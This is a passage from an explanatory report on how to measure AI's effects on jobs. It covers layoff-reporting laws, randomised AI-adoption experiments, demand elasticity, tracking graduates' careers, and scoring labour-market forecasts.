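Companies that buy AI also have an interest in how its effects are described. Brookings points out that a chief executive can blame AI for a hiring freeze with more pride than they can admit to overhiring after the pandemic. Google has endorsed bipartisan bills in Congress on training and support for workers, but that is a much smaller commitment than letting outsiders decide which usage figures to release. The safest arrangement would be for a statistical office to decide in advance which figures to publish and when, then publish them whatever the results.

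Money is a smaller obstacle. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promises £10 million a year for research on how AI will reshape jobs and industry, or about 30 pence per worker. The same sum would pay for 1,000 retraining places at £10,000 each. A minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026) puts the additional funding for the institute at £23 million.

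### Monitoring and reporting laws

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, announced that Stanford's new AI Economic Indicators will include monthly updates of their payroll results. These updates are the quickest monitoring available and should show a change in the hiring of young people within weeks. However, they cannot correct an unrepresentative sample, and the researchers say that their estimates have become more sensitive to method once they account for each firm's overall hiring.

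American lawmakers have mostly tried to make employers report job losses due to AI. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and work introduced in Congress in the year to March 2026, and several more have followed. None of the federal proposals below had become law by early December.

| Law or proposal | What it would provide | Status |
|---|---|---|
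| New York layoff notices | A box to tick if AI contributed to a layoff | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut AI law | Layoff notices that cover AI and other technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Notices of AI-related mass layoffs, with quarterly state totals | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly reports from businesses with more than 50 employees | Passed by both houses in June 2026, awaiting signature in late August |
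| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Reports of AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | New survey questions, a research hub and tracking of moves between jobs | Introduced in December 2025, Senate hearing in July 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | A voluntary federal scheme | In a Senate committee |
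| Great American AI Act | Layoff rules and labour-market monitoring | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes the state rules on layoffs and the Clarity Act. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) cover New York's pending law. The last two rows draw on the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* and Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

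New York's experience is discouraging because no employer filed a layoff notice citing AI in the year after the state added the box. Yet Giella reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI nationwide so far in 2026, 21% of all cuts it recorded. Employers may well give one reason on a legal form and another to investors. Neither source shows how many of those jobs would have survived without AI, and GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to it.

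Even if employers filled in layoff notices honestly, the notices would miss most of the change seen so far, because it has come through reduced hiring. It would be more useful to ask employers how many juniors they hired, how many vacancies they left open and which tasks they moved to AI. Researchers could then estimate how much of the change AI caused, instead of relying on employers to say. The PREPARE Act comes closest to this, since it would add questions about AI to federal surveys and track how people move between affected jobs.

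### Offering AI at random

Linked records still leave the problem that firms choose when to adopt AI. Chandar proposes that an AI company offer discounts to a random selection of firms. Suppose 60% of the firms offered a discount adopt the system and 40% of the others do. The effect of adopting, for firms that the discount persuaded, is then

difference in outcome / difference in adoption

If the discount raises the share of firms adopting AI by 20 percentage points, and junior hiring is 1% lower among the firms offered it, then adoption reduces junior hiring by 5% (1% / 0.2).

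The division also magnifies the noise. If firms' yearly employment growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an experiment with 1,000 firms in each group would estimate the effect on employment to within about 9 points. With 20,000 in each group, the margin would be about 2 points, but only a large supplier has that many business customers. Chandar would ideally have started such a test in the early days of AI. Many firms in the comparison group now use chatbots already, so a new experiment would work better with a discount on something less common, such as agents that run a whole process.

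Randomising by town as well as by firm would show some of what happens to competitors. A supplier could offer discounts to no accountants in 30 towns, a quarter of them in another 30, and three quarters in a further 30. If accountants without the discount lose more staff in towns where more of their competitors have it, they are probably losing business to firms that use AI. In the earlier example of two firms with 100 clients each, this comparison would reveal the 15 jobs that the rival lost. Comparing total employment across the three groups of towns would also show whether local gains outweigh local losses, though with 90 towns researchers could detect only large effects. The design suits accountants and estate agents better than online services and, like any regional comparison, misses nationwide effects.

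Public bodies often lack the staff to install a new system everywhere at once. They could decide the order by lottery and compare offices that have the system with those still waiting. The comparison ends when the last office gets it, so it measures only the first year or two. The UK government plans AI Advisory Growth Labs to try out AI in workplaces, starting with legal services. If more law firms applied than the labs could take, choosing them by lottery would let researchers compare the firms chosen with those turned away and measure how AI affects the hiring and training of junior lawyers.

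Lotteries could also show which kinds of support work for displaced workers, which is the evidence that would help governments soonest. When more people apply for wage insurance or a training course than the budget covers, drawing lots is a fair way to choose and creates a comparison group. Offering places to a fifth of applicants in some areas and four fifths in others would show whether the people helped take jobs that other jobseekers would have got. Results on who found work would be available within about two years, but results on earnings would take longer.

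### Prices, sales and demand

Statistical offices would need each service's price, number sold and hours of labour per unit to learn whether lower prices raise sales enough to offset the labour saved. Suppose AI cuts the price of a contract review by 20%, sales rise by 15% and each review takes 30% less labour. The demand elasticity is then about 0.6, and total hours fall by about a fifth (0.7 × 1.15 = 0.805).

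Sales might have risen for another reason, such as a property boom. Researchers therefore need price changes that weren't caused by demand, such as those that occur when some regions let software do the work before others. A single firm could vary its prices at random, but many of its new customers would come from competitors, so the result would overstate how much the whole market responds to price. Differences in quality also complicate the comparison, because a review that costs half as much but misses a costly clause is a worse product as well as a cheaper one.

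The UK government lists demand responses and workers' movement between jobs among the untested assumptions in current models. The new institute will support official work on measuring the output and quality of services. Good estimates of demand responses for ten large services would improve those models more than another exposure score for every occupation. The estimates would need regular updating, because demand for legal advice could become saturated, as demand for cloth did.

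### Counting new work early

New kinds of work appear late in payroll statistics, especially when people start by working for themselves. Palagashvili asked Congress for a timely count of new one-person businesses. Business registrations would supply that count within weeks. The UK government has listed new roles among six groups of indicators to monitor. Software could search job advertisements and survey answers for tasks and titles that do not match any existing description, and people could check the results.

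Counts of new businesses and job titles need follow-up interviews. Someone who registers a business after losing a job may have only five hours of paid work a week, and an "AI workflow lead" may be an office manager with a new title. Interviewers could ask a sample of these people how many hours they work, what they did before and who used to do their tasks, then interview them again after one and three years. Running the same software on job advertisements from the 1990s would show how many apparently new titles became lasting occupations.

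### Following careers from the first job

Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds start jobs in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 14% compared with 2022, though this is only just statistically significant. They note that the people not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to college. A survey that follows each person only briefly cannot show how those choices turn out. They suggest studying recent graduates with qualifications for exposed work as a possible next step.

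A government could link university records to tax records for everyone who graduated from 2018 onwards. The first graduates affected are already at work, so researchers need not wait for a new cohort. Employers' recruitment records would improve the study by letting researchers compare applicants who narrowly got a junior job with the very similar applicants who narrowly missed one.

By 2028, people who started work in 2023 will have five years of earnings. An initial 10% shortfall relative to similar people would by then be 5% if it halves every five years, or still 10% if it never closes. A study with 3,200 people in each group could measure the gap to within 2.5 percentage points, enough to tell these cases apart, if the standard deviation of individual earnings is about half the average. Over a 40-year career, the difference between the two cases is worth more than three years' pay.

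Pay doesn't measure how much someone has learned, so the study could also test a sample of junior lawyers every few years on finding the errors in a contract, with and without AI. Researchers would still have to wait until at least the 2040s to learn whether those who fell behind had recovered by mid-career.

### Testing the forecasts

Long-range forecasts of job loss have a poor record. A prominent index of the jobs that could move abroad classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth, according to Massenkoff and McCrory. The index rated whether a job could move, much as exposure scores rate whether AI could do a task. A high rating did not mean that employers would move the job, or that employment in the occupation would fall if they moved some of its jobs. Such a warning can be tested only if it specifies how many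 jobs will be lost and by when.

Forecasts from a model of AI's employment effects also have to be compared with a simple baseline. Massenkoff and McCrory report that the US government's occupational forecasts have predicted the direction of change correctly but have added little predictive value beyond a straight-line extension of past trends. If an elaborate model of AI's effects can't predict better than this baseline over three years, there is little reason yet to trust it.

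In *Position*, Yong Suk Lee argues that forecasting AI's effect on work should become a core problem for machine learning, because its researchers have long studied how to make predictions when conditions change. Lee proposes public competitions in which teams use the same data to forecast employment, wages or AI adoption. Labour-market specialists would choose the targets, and organisers would score the forecasts repeatedly as results came in.

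One suitable measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that customer service employment will fall by more than 5% in two years. The score is 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If only half of the forecaster's 80% predictions come true, their average score is 0.34, which is worse than always answering 50%. Employment figures are often revised, so the rules should specify which release counts.

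Researchers should also publish their methods before the results are known, so that they cannot choose a test to suit the results. Massenkoff and McCrory have done this with a comparison that could detect a rise of about one percentage point in unemployment among exposed workers relative to others. It would detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the most exposed quarter of jobs doubled from 3% to 6%. But it would show no AI effect if unemployment rose equally in every group, and it leaves out people who stop looking for work. Tests published in advance should therefore also cover labour-force participation and hiring.

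Researchers could test a forecasting method more quickly on past technologies. For example, they could use it with only the data available in 1920 to predict what would happen to telephone operators and to the girls who would otherwise have followed them into the job. There are few such cases, so a method could fit them all by luck. Language models pose a further problem because their training data includes what happened. Lee describes a simulation that uses language models to represent 8.4 million New Yorkers, which its developers checked against official statistics. A good match with the past may partly reflect memorised outcomes, so predictions about future years are a fairer test for these systems.

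Lee argues that firms, workers and investors already act on forecasts, many of them bad, in reply to the objection that markets will adjust without forecasts. A more serious problem is that a model that is accurate over two years may not be accurate over twenty. A recession could also make a model that was right about the long run score badly in the short term.

Data collected now cannot show what employment will be in 2050, but early results can make some scenarios much less likely. Suppose someone gives equal weight to three views, which predict recovery, a permanent fall in demand and lasting harm to careers. Suppose also that these views imply a 60%, 10% and 40% chance, respectively, that junior hiring in exposed jobs will be back at its 2022 level by 2029. If hiring did recover by then, the weight on a permanent fall would drop from 33% to 9%. A second, independent result with the same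 probabilities would cut it to 2%. The calculation works only if people who hold each view commit to such numbers beforehand. If a different kind of AI then emerged, they would need to make new predictions, because evidence about chatbots might not apply.

Some of the data can only be collected now. Researchers in 2040 will still be able to consult tax records from 2026, but it will be too late to survey that year's junior lawyers about how many hours they spent using AI or what a senior colleague taught them.
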